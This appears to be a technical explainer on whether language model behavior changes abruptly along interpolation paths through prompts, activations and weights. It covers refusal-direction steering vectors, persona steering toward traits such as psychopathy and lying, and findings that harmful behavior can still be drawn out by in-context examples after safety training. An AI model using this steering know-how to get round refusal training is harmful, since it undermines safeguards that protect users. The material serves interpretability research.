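# Abrupt changes in language model behavior along paths through prompts, activations and weights

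## What an interpolation experiment measures and when a change counts as abrupt

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Software picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers can alter the result by changing the text, overwriting numbers that the model computes along the way, or changing the stored numbers that make up the model. Interpolation means going from one state of the model to another in small steps and observing the behavior in between.

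A model's behavior can change gradually or abruptly along a path. The model may refuse to answer a question slightly more often at each step, or it may answer almost every time for most of the path and then refuse almost every time after one more small step. An engineer who wants to set a control to an intermediate value needs to know which pattern to expect.

Most experiments on this question use models with about 0.5 to 30 billion parameters that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Few outsiders can edit the internals of the largest commercial models, so it is unclear how much of the evidence applies to them.

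### How a model turns text into probabilities

The fragments, called tokens, are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Training adjusts the stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which then stay fixed while the model runs. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a language model computes at one layer and one token position. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position. Both steps add their output to a running vector at that position, called the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

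After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the user sets. If there are only two possible tokens, the formula for token 1's probability reduces to p = σ((z_1 − z_2)/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic function. The quantity inside σ is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of token 1's probability to token 2's. The software can draw a token at random according to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy decoding).

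Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used an established method to find a refusal direction in the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They averaged the activations at the token that ends the user's message, once over harmful requests and once over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the model's activations can make the model refuse a harmless request. A vector used in this way is called a steering vector. Steering replaces an activation x with x + s·v, where v is the steering vector and s is the steering strength.

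### The common recipe

Nearly every interpolation experiment has the same form. The researcher chooses two endpoints A and B, computes the points

x(t) = (1 − t)A + tB

for values of t between 0 and 1, runs the model at each point, and plots some measure of the output against t. At t = 0 the model is in state A, at t = 1 it is in state B, and at t = 0.3 it has gone 30% of the way.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, give a clean example. One of their prompt pairs is "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". A and B are the activations after the first layer, at the last token of each prompt. The researchers overwrote that activation with each of 50 evenly spaced blends, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final vector had moved from its value at A, as a fraction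 of the whole distance to B. They also tracked the difference in logits between the two prompts' top predictions. (They were looking for stable regions, areas of activation space where small changes barely alter the output.)

Besides activations, A and B can be the embeddings of two prompts or the complete weights of two models that share an architecture. With weights, the formula averages the models number by number. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss, the error that training minimises, stays low all along the line between them. Steering is also an interpolation, with B = A + s_max·v and t equal to the fraction of the maximum strength in use.

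Choosing a straight path affects the result. If two activations have equal length and are at right angles, their midpoint is 29% shorter than either, so a model may react to the lost length as well as to the changed direction. Finlayson and colleagues used circles around the origin instead, which keep the length constant, after straight paths proved hard to interpret where the vectors became very long. The activation at t = 0.5 may also be one that no real text would produce. At that point, the experiment measures the network's response to a constructed state. This is useful for understanding steering, which constructs such states on purpose, but less informative about ordinary use.

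### Why a true discontinuity is rare

In a standard network, a curve that stays flat and then appears to leap is still continuous. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, is a real-analytic function of its weights and input embeddings jointly. Real-analytic functions are smooth, so they have no jumps. The transformer's components are multiplication, exponentials, division by a quantity that never reaches zero and a smooth nonlinearity. These are all analytic, and so is any composition of them. The same reasoning covers an activation that a researcher inserts halfway up, since the layers above it consist of the same components. The theorem excludes networks whose nonlinearity has a corner, but those networks are also continuous.

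Sparse mixture-of-experts models are the real exception. For each token, a small router scores many sub-networks ("experts"), runs the few with the highest scores and skips the rest. Where the last expert selected ties with the first one left out, an arbitrarily small change swaps them, and the output jumps. In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that these ties fill no volume in the input space. However, a simple two-way tie forms a surface, like a wall in a room, and they prove that a random walk will eventually hit such a surface with probability one. Mixture-of-experts designs are now common in leading models. The models that Janiak and colleagues tested have no router, so any steepness they found must have another cause.

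A continuous curve can still climb from almost 0 to almost 1 over an arbitrarily short distance. In a network without routing, a "discontinuity" is therefore either a steep slope or a result of how the experimenter reads the output.

### A worked example

Suppose the probability of refusal along a path is

p(t) = σ(k(t − t0))

where t0 is the point at which refusal and compliance are equally likely, and k sets the steepness. This is what the two-token formula gives when the logit difference changes at a constant rate, and it is also the form predicted by one mathematical account that treats steering as a shift in a model's beliefs. The slope is k·p(1 − p), which peaks at t0 with the value k/4. The transition width is the stretch over which p rises from 10% to 90%. Since p = 0.9 requires k(t − t0) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, and p = 0.1 requires the same number with a minus sign, the width is 2 × 2.197/k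 ≈ 4.39/k.

| | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum slope | 2.5 | 25 |
| Transition width | 0.44 | 0.044 |
| p just before the midpoint (t0 − 0.05) | 38% | 0.7% |
| p just after the midpoint (t0 + 0.05) | 62% | 99.3% |
| Where greedy decoding switches | t0 | t0 |

A probability that rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 would have a width of 0.8. At k = 10 the width is a bit more than half of that, so most people would call the change gradual. At k = 100 it is about an eighteenth of the straight-line width. There is no agreed cut-off between "gradual" and "abrupt", which is a good reason to report the width itself.

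The transition width is measured as a fraction of the path, so if a researcher moves B twice as far away in the same direction, the same transition becomes half as wide. Widths from different experiments are comparable only if the paths have similar lengths or the widths are in units of actual distance. The spacing of the test points also limits how narrow a transition the experiment can resolve. With 50 points the gap is about 0.02, so a transition 0.044 wide contains two or three of them, and one a tenth as wide would look exactly like a jump.

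Both columns of the table are straight lines in log-odds, with slopes of 10 and 100. An abrupt change in probability therefore does not require an abrupt change inside the network. If the log-odds changes steadily and fast enough, the logistic function flattens the probability curve on either side of the jump. Only a log-odds curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again would suggest that something in the layers resists small changes.

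### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. In the example, it produces compliance at every point before t0 and refusal at every point after it, whether k is 10 or 100. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, so the steepness becomes k/T and the width becomes 4.39·T/k. A curve with k = 10 sampled at T = 0.1 is therefore identical to one with k = 100 sampled at T = 1. Greedy decoding is the limit as T goes to zero, where the width vanishes, so an experiment that records only greedy output will show an abrupt switch even if the underlying probabilities change gradually. Greedy output can also hide a large change, because the text stays the same when the probability of refusal rises from 1% to 49%.

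Small rounding differences can change a model's greedy output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats that round slightly differently. Across six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different greedy outputs. For the smallest model, 59 of 100 math problems gave different outputs. The median gap between the top two logits where those outputs diverged was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases it was exactly zero. In matched cases where the outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a near-tie in which "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in one run, while "know" led by about six points in the other. Such changes in output are not evidence of a cliff in the model's behavior,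 because the top two options were almost level and rounding determined which came first.

Anyone who can read the logits can easily fix this problem by plotting the probability or the log-odds. The point where the greedy output switches is an estimate of t0, but it gives no information about the width of the change.

### Pass/fail scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes an argument about model size that applies equally to interpolation. Earlier researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lacked entirely and larger ones suddenly had. The paper points out that these reports relied heavily on scores that give a whole answer 1 or 0. In one hand-annotated collection, more than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under one of two scores, which check whether the output matches the target exactly or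 whether the correct option in a multiple-choice question gets the highest probability.

Scoring by exact match makes a smooth change look sudden. If each token is right with probability p, roughly independently, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability about p^L. Suppose answers are 20 tokens long and p rises linearly from 0.5 to 1 as the position t along the path goes from 0 to 1. Halfway along, p is 0.75 and the pass rate is 0.3%. The pass rate reaches 10% at t = 0.78 and 90% at t = 0.99, so most of the increase comes in the last quarter of the path, even though p rises at a constant rate.

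Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the sharp rise became smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above chance.

Pass/fail scoring may not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to improve only once training loss had fallen below a threshold. The threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, adds that some discontinuities persist as two separate clusters of results among models that differ only in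 their random initialization. A jump found with pass/fail scoring is therefore worth re-measuring on a continuous scale, and it is more credible if it remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also varying the prompts, separating easy cases from hard ones, and looking for internal quantities that change before the visible jump.

The problem is hard to avoid when measuring refusal, because the usual score is a yes/no judgment of the whole reply. The share of refusals among many sampled replies is continuous and recovers much of the information lost in a single judgment.

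### One early token that decides the rest

A model conditions each token on all the tokens before it, so one choice near the start can settle the whole reply. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how often this happens in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They went through an answer token by token, swapped in each alternative with at least a 5% probability, and sampled 30 continuations from each swap to see which final answers they reached. For one question about an actress, the distribution over final answers held steady until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" rather than "Robin". After that, the wrong answer was practically certain. With 30 questions per task, the share with at least one such abrupt change ranged from 0% for a coin-flip puzzle to 63% for a task of joining the last letters of names, with 43% for a general-knowledge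 test.

Suppose that along an interpolation path, refusals open with "Sorry" and answers open with "Sure", and the rest of the text always follows from the opening. The probability of "Sorry" rises gently, with k = 10. At t0, half of the sampled replies are full refusals and half are full answers. Anyone who reads only one reply at each point will see two completely different texts side by side and may conclude that the behavior changes abruptly. But the refusal rate over many samples rises exactly as gradually as the probability of "Sorry", with the same width of 0.44. A large difference between replies therefore doesn't show that their probabilities change steeply.

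The first token can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a change. If refusals and answers both tend to begin with "I", the probability of the first token may stay level along the whole path while the decision shifts at the second or third token. Measuring the logits at one position is precise, but it has to be the position where the decision happens. Finlayson and colleagues found that, at least in Llama 3 8B Instruct, steering the activation at a single token position was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

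### Averaging many curves

Greedy decoding and pass/fail scoring mostly exaggerate how abrupt a change is, while averaging over prompts tends to hide abrupt changes. If a thousand prompts each have a sharp transition of width 0.044, with midpoints spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean at any t is roughly the share of prompts that have already flipped, which is t. The averaged curve is therefore close to a straight line with a width of about 0.8, even though every individual curve is sharp.

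The learning theorist Estes warned long ago that an average learning curve could come from an endless variety of individual ones, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recalls. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that neuroscientists came to see reward learning in animals as slow partly because they averaged over animals that had each improved suddenly, at different times. The same thing happens during language model training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate a smooth overall loss curve by groups of examples and directions of weight change, and find sudden improvements that the overall curve had hidden. A flat stretch in the overall curve is therefore no evidence against a sudden change, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes.

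A better procedure is to measure each curve before summarising. Janiak and colleagues took the maximum slope of each curve over 1,000 prompt pairs and reported the median slope, which doesn't depend on where the jumps fall. They point out that their plots of the median curve do depend on it. Fitting a separate k and t0 to each prompt also works. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest shifting the curves so that they all cross a chosen threshold at the same place, then averaging them. With noisy data this can create a small artificial step, because it aligns the curves at points where the noise happened to be upward.

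### What "phase transition" means

Papers on abrupt changes in neural networks often borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, where it has a stricter meaning. When water boils, its density drops suddenly as liquid becomes vapor. Density here is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) explains that some such quantity jumps discontinuously in a first-order transition, and that a perfectly sharp transition requires an infinity somewhere in the system, usually in its size. According to *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009), a finite system shows only a very steep rise. A pot of water has so many molecules that such a steep change can't be distinguished from a jump.

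For the worked example, a physicist would want to see k grow without limit as the system grows, so that the width 4.39/k shrinks toward zero. One model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt length gives only one value of k. To support the strict claim, an experimenter would have to vary some measure of size, such as the number of parameters or the prompt length, and show that the transition keeps narrowing.

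Most uses of "phase transition" in this field are looser, and some authors say so. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, define it as a sudden shift in a system's qualitative behavior as some control parameter changes. Their method compares the distribution of a model's outputs just below and just above each setting and looks for peaks in the difference. When they varied the temperature of a 70-million-parameter model, peaks appeared near 0.02 and 0.5. A peak shows where the output changes fastest, but every logistic curve has such a point, including the gradual one with k = 10. In the limit of closely spaced settings, their measure becomes proportional to k²·p(1 − p), which peaks at t0 for any k. Whether the change is abrupt depends on the peak's height and width.

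## Mathematical models that predict a threshold

The worked example in the last section used a logistic curve with an arbitrary steepness k and midpoint t0. Two papers from 2026 derive curves of this kind from assumptions about what happens inside a language model. One gives a formula for the midpoint and checks it against several models. The other derives how increasing the steering strength affects single words, whole concepts and the quality of the text.

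### Deriving the log-odds formula

Researchers can make a model behave differently by putting examples of the behavior in the prompt, which they call in-context learning, or by adding a steering vector to its activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both methods with one equation. (Bigelow also led the study of forking paths, but this is separate work.)

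Let c be a behavior, such as answering questions the way a psychopath would, and let c′ be every other way of answering. For a prompt x, Bayes' theorem gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log-odds of the behavior. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which measure how likely the behavior was before the prompt. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better c accounts for the prompt than c′ does. Applying the logistic function σ to the sum of the two terms gives the probability of the behavior.

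Suppose the prompt contains N answered questions, and every answer fits c. The paper assumes that a hypothesis's log-likelihood falls by a fixed amount for each answer that contradicts it. The log-likelihood of c then stays the same while that of c′ falls by N units, so the evidence grows in proportion to N. But real models gain less from each additional example. Earlier work found that the loss on the nth example, measured above its floor, falls roughly as A/n^δ for constants A and δ, and Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence to match. Summing A/n^δ over N examples gives about A·N^(1−δ)/(1−δ), so the evidence is γN^(1−δ), where γ = A/(1−δ). If δ = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

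For steering, the paper relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores each concept as a direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the directions of other concepts, so that a linear function of the activation gives the concept's log-odds. Adding s·v to the activation then changes the log-odds by a·s, where a depends on the steering vector v but not on the prompt. Because this shift is the same for every prompt, it has the same effect as changing the prior.

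Writing b for the log prior odds without steering, the whole model is

log-odds = a·s + b + γN^(1−δ)

(The paper's symbols for s and δ are m and α.) With N fixed, the log-odds is linear in s, so the probability follows the logistic curve from the last section, with k = a and a transition width of 4.39/a in units of steering strength.

### Where the crossover falls and how sharp it is

The behavior becomes more likely than not when the log-odds passes zero. Setting the formula to zero gives γN^(1−δ) = −(a·s + b), and solving for N gives the crossover:

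N* = [−(a·s + b)/γ]^(1/(1−δ))

This has a solution only when a·s + b is negative. If it is positive, the behavior is already the more likely one with no examples.

With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the formula reduces to N* = (4 − s)². The crossover is then at 16 examples without steering, at 9 with s = 1 and at 25 with s = −1. Multiplying a, b and γ by 5 doesn't move any crossover, because the factor cancels in the fraction, but it puts every log-odds value five times as far from zero.

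| | a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 | a = 5, b = −20, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover at s = −1, 0 and 1 | 25, 16 and 9 examples | 25, 16 and 9 examples |
| Probability after 9 examples, s = 0 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Probability after 25 examples, s = 0 | 73% | 99.3% |
| Examples at which it reaches 10% and 90%, s = 0 | about 3 and 38 | about 13 and 20 |
| Width in steering strength, N fixed | 4.39 | 0.88 |

So the location of a threshold depends on the ratios of the constants, and its sharpness depends on their size.

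Steering and examples can replace each other, but not at a fixed rate. In the worked example, one unit of steering toward the behavior reduces the number of examples needed by 7. One unit against it requires 9 more examples, and a second unit requires another 11. The rate changes because later examples add less evidence, so it takes more of them to cancel each further unit of steering.

How sudden the switch looks also depends on the axis. Researchers usually plot the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, where the slope of the log-odds at the crossover is (1−δ) times the size of a·s + b. A behavior that starts out less likely therefore appears to switch more suddenly. With the first set of constants, the rise from 10% to 90% takes a twelvefold increase in examples at s = 0 and less than a sevenfold increase at s = −1. Counted in examples, however, the rise is longer at s = −1, where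 it takes 44 examples, than at s = 0, where it takes 35.

### The test on persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on five sets of questions about personality. Three cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two cover nihilistic views (that nothing is morally right or wrong, and that life has no meaning). Each set has 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona's answer is yes to half of them and no to the other half, so a model can't match the persona just by agreeing with everything.

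The researchers put between 0 and 128 answered questions in the prompt, asked a new one, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the logits. Using probabilities avoids the false jumps that greedy decoding and pass/fail scoring can create. They made each steering vector by subtracting the average activation for non-matching answers from the average for matching ones, and added it at the layer where it worked best (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). For each prompt length, they averaged over 100 random sequences of examples. With 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages for each combination of model and persona.

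To check the predictions, they repeatedly left out about three neighboring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 on average for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossovers. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the study, adopted a persona after only a few examples, and the formula predicted its probabilities with a correlation of 0.98.

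The formula also worked fairly well outside these personas. For traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. In another test, the model had to learn a swapped labeling scheme from examples of financial news in which the labels positive, neutral and negative had traded places. That took many more examples, but the correlation was 0.96.

These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but they are stronger evidence that it predicts where the switch happens than that it predicts how sharp the switch is. Much of the data lies on plateaus near 0% or 100%, so almost any S-curve that puts the switch in the right place will correlate well. The strengths left out of the fit were also close to strengths included in it. The researchers fitted new constants for each dataset, so predicting the threshold for a new behavior would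 require first collecting data on that behavior.

The paper reports that the formula fits averages better than individual responses. Averaging can hide sharp transitions, so the fitted constants may understate how abruptly a model's behavior changes for a particular prompt.

The paper reports several other limits. It uses only one method of making steering vectors, and its theory covers only a concept and its opposite. Steering had a clear effect in only one layer or a few, and in phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, it had no clear effect at all. The straight line holds only for moderate strengths, roughly between −3 and 3 for the three darker personas in Llama-3.1-8B and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. When steering was strong enough, the probability of the persona's answer went to 50%, even with a long prompt full of examples.

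### Whether the fit supports the Bayesian explanation

A formula can predict well even if the explanation behind it is wrong. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared how well four kinds of curve fitted the behavior of small models trained on artificial sequences. One was a Bayesian law similar to the formula above, but without the discount for later examples. The others were two power laws and a logistic curve, none of them based on Bayesian reasoning. All four fitted almost equally well, with typical errors between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average value.

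The curves did differ when Arora and colleagues fitted them to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had the smallest error, at 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the better power law and 8.1% for the logistic curve. Extrapolation is a harder test than interpolation, so this result gives some support to the Bayesian account, but it doesn't show that any part of the network computes a prior and updates it. That may not matter much for predicting thresholds, because the crossover formula depends only on the sum of terms, not on what produces them.

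Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into a chat assistant. Their fitted law suggests that this training made harmful behavior less likely at the start (lower b) but didn't weaken the effect of examples (unchanged γ). In the invented example above, lowering b from −4 to −6 moves the crossover from 16 examples to 36, so the behavior takes more examples to bring out but can still occur.

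*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) treats steering as a shift in prior odds and uses this idea to control what a model learns from its training data.

The prediction that log-odds change linearly with steering strength s has held up less well. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B at the same layers as Bigelow and colleagues, using the psychopathy questions and other tasks. The log-odds rose linearly only at low strengths, then the curve bent and leveled off. They propose that this happens because ordinary activations lie close to a thin surface, or manifold, in activation space, and the later layers stop working reliably when steering pushes an activation too far from it.

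Xu and colleagues put this into the formula by multiplying the linear part by a factor D(s), which is close to 1 near the surface and shrinks with distance from it:

log-odds = (α·s + β)·D(s) + b

For steering vectors, the revised formula accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation in the log-odds. This is less striking than it sounds, because the formula has nine constants, including three in D(s) for positive strengths and three for negative ones. But the log-odds do bend in the data, and the simpler formula can't produce that bend. If D(s) shrinks fast enough, the log-odds will turn back toward b, so more steering produces less of the behavior.

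### Why single words rise and then fall

Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes a choice between two answers, but a model writing freely chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, many of which may express the same concept. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) study this case by simplifying the language model enough to prove results about it.

In this setup, each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. The example vocabulary has nine letters: three lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek. A context such as "aab" contains letters of only one kind, and every letter is more likely after a context of its own kind than after a context of another kind. The model has no attention or stacked layers. It assigns each context a vector, which training can set freely, and multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the logits.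 Training is assumed to be perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data.

The steering vector v is the average vector for contexts that show the target concept, minus the average for contexts that don't. Because the step from vector to logits is linear, adding s·v to a context's vector adds s·M(z) to the logit of each token z. Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. After steering, the probability of token z is

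p_s(z) = p(z)·e^(s·M(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(s·M(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, and the division makes the total 1 again.

In an invented example with three tokens, the target concept is joy. "Cheerful" has M = 1, "ecstatic" has M = 2 and "table", which is unrelated to joy, has M = 0.

| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
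|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cheerful" | 9% | 20% | 32% | 27% | 14% | 2% |
| "ecstatic" | 1% | 6% | 26% | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| "table" | 90% | 74% | 43% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Both joy words (before rounding) | 10% | 26% | 57% | 87% | 97% | 99.9% |

"Cheerful" becomes more likely at first and then loses out, although it belongs to the target concept. The derivative of the formula explains this:

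dp_s(z)/ds = p_s(z)·(M(z) − M̄)

M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own M is above this average. But stronger steering moves probability toward tokens with high M, so the average rises, at a rate equal to the variance of M, which is positive unless all tokens have the same M. In the example, "cheerful" has an M of 1, so it starts to decline when the average passes 1, at a strength of about 2.25.

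Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering strength increases, the probability of each token rises to a single peak and then falls, except for tokens with the very highest or lowest M. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it. A researcher who tracks one word could easily conclude that steering has stopped working when the probability has only moved to a more extreme word for the same concept.

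### Why the whole concept follows an S-curve

Adding up the probabilities of the target concept's tokens removes the rise and fall. The log-odds of the concept grows at a rate equal to the average M of the tokens inside it minus the average M of the tokens outside it, with both averages weighted by current probabilities. Since M is positive inside the concept and never positive outside, this rate is always positive, and the concept's probability rises toward 1 along an S-curve.

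The curve differs slightly from the logistic curve because the log-odds can grow at a changing rate. In the joy example, the log-odds grows by 1.1 per unit of strength at the start, when "cheerful" is the main joy word, and by nearly 2 at the end, when "ecstatic" is. The rate can never exceed the difference between the highest and lowest M in the vocabulary, which limits how sharp the transition can be. Going from 10% to 90% requires the log-odds to rise by 4.39, so with a maximum rate of 2 it takes at least 2.2 units of strength. In the example it takes 3.2.

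### What steering costs

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small s, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that the loss increases by about

½·s²·(average variance of M)

The variance is over the tokens that might come next, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to s, because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible loss, and near the bottom of a valley the ground is almost level. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage. The probability of the target concept, by contrast, begins to rise in direct proportion to s, so a little steering is cheap compared with what it achieves. (*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines how this kind of curvature differs between directions of the steering vector.)

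The quadratic rule applies only near zero. For very strong steering, the authors leave the simplified model behind and prove a result about real transformers. Each layer of a typical transformer normalizes its input, meaning that it rescales the vector to a standard length, before processing it. What the later layers add to the residual stream therefore stays within fixed bounds, however large s is. At the last layer, the residual stream has the form

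original activation + s·v + (a bounded remainder)

As s grows, s·v becomes much larger than the other two terms. A final normalization rescales the sum to a standard length, leaving only the direction of v. The logits therefore approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector and not on the prompt. Because those values are finite, several tokens can keep some of the probability. In the simplified model, which has no normalization, the tokens with the highest M would take all of it. The loss also levels off, because the model makes the same prediction everywhere.

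This result may explain why the persona experiments ended up at 50%. If the model gives "Yes" the same probability after every question, it matches the persona on some fraction q of the questions where yes is the right answer and on 1 − q of those where no is right. There are as many questions of one kind as the other, so the average is 50% for any q. Adding examples to the prompt wouldn't help, because the output no longer depends on the prompt.

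Based on these results, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens. The second is to search below it for the strength that brings out the concept most without raising the loss past an acceptable limit.

### The test on eleven models

The predictions were tested on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, by steering toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, flattery and medicine. The steering vectors usually came from averaging activations over 500 generated texts that showed the concept and 500 that didn't. Unlike those of Bigelow and colleagues, these tests mostly checked the shapes of the curves and involved no prediction of where a threshold would fall.

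The predictions about single tokens and loss matched the results well. In middle and late layers, the probability of most tracked tokens rose and then fell, while that of a few kept rising. Early layers showed the same shapes, but the tokens often had little to do with the concept. On a million tokens of web text, the loss in every model was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flat at high strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as steering toward "evil" increased.

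The S-curve prediction was less reliable for whole concepts, and the paper describes it as "more often true than false" in that case. The researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to check whether the concept was present. Steering early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. The concept of lying gave messier curves than joy. In some cases the most likely token became a dash or a period, so the replies turned into punctuation and no longer expressed the concept.

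At least one irregularity came from the measurement. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came largely from replies with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judging model wrongly counted as evil. Stricter instructions for the judge removed much of this early rise. The original instructions accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so text with a high score on these curves contains the concept but may still be useless.

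### How the two models compare

With two possible answers, the two accounts give the same curve. One token is inside the concept and one is outside, so the difference between their M values is constant and the log-odds is a straight line in s. That difference corresponds to the constant a in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. With more tokens the line bends, but the M values limit how much.

The simplified model doesn't capture how steering depends on the prompt, because its steering vector favors the same tokens after every prompt. It can't account for the persona results, where the same vector made "Yes" more likely for some questions and "No" for others. The layers above the steered one must be computing which answer fits the persona, and the simplified model has no such layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same limitation in experiments on real models. When they steered the final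 layer, the tokens that dominated under strong steering had extreme M values, but when they steered a middle layer, the dominant tokens generally did not.

Each prediction rests on its own assumptions, and some are much safer than others.

| Prediction | Main assumption behind it | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| N examples add γN^(1−δ) to the log-odds | Every example shows the behavior, and later ones count for less according to a power law | Examples that contradict the behavior cancel part of the evidence |
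| Steering adds a·s for every prompt | A linear formula reads the concept from the activation | The shift varies with the prompt or fades at high strength |
| Most single tokens rise, then fall | The step from the steered vector to the logits is linear | A token may have several peaks |
| The target concept rises throughout | Each token belongs to one concept and is more likely after contexts of that concept | Steering promotes unrelated tokens, such as punctuation |
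| Loss grows with the square of s near zero | Training was perfect | A little steering in the right direction lowers the loss |
| Very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt | The model normalizes its activations in every layer and at the end | One token may take all the probability |

The last assumption is the safest, because it describes how developers build most transformers. Few concepts correspond to a fixed list of words, so the fourth assumption is the weakest, and the prediction that depends on it also did worst in the experiments.

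Both models produce smooth curves, with no true discontinuity. The steepness of the curves depends on constants that researchers have to measure, so both models are compatible with either a very abrupt change or a gradual one. The flat-steep-flat log-odds curve mentioned in the last section would count against them if it appeared at moderate strengths while the output still depended on the prompt. Neither formula has a term for layers that correct small changes to an activation.

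## Experiments that interpolate between the activations of two prompts

If a model's layers cancel small changes to an activation, an interpolation curve should be flat near both ends and steep in between. Researchers look for this shape by overwriting an activation in an early layer and measuring how much the last layer's output changes.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) introduced the method in an interim report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They gave ten-token snippets of web text to GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters. They changed the last token's activation after the first layer, then ran the other eleven layers. They measured the effect by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and by the distance between late activations.

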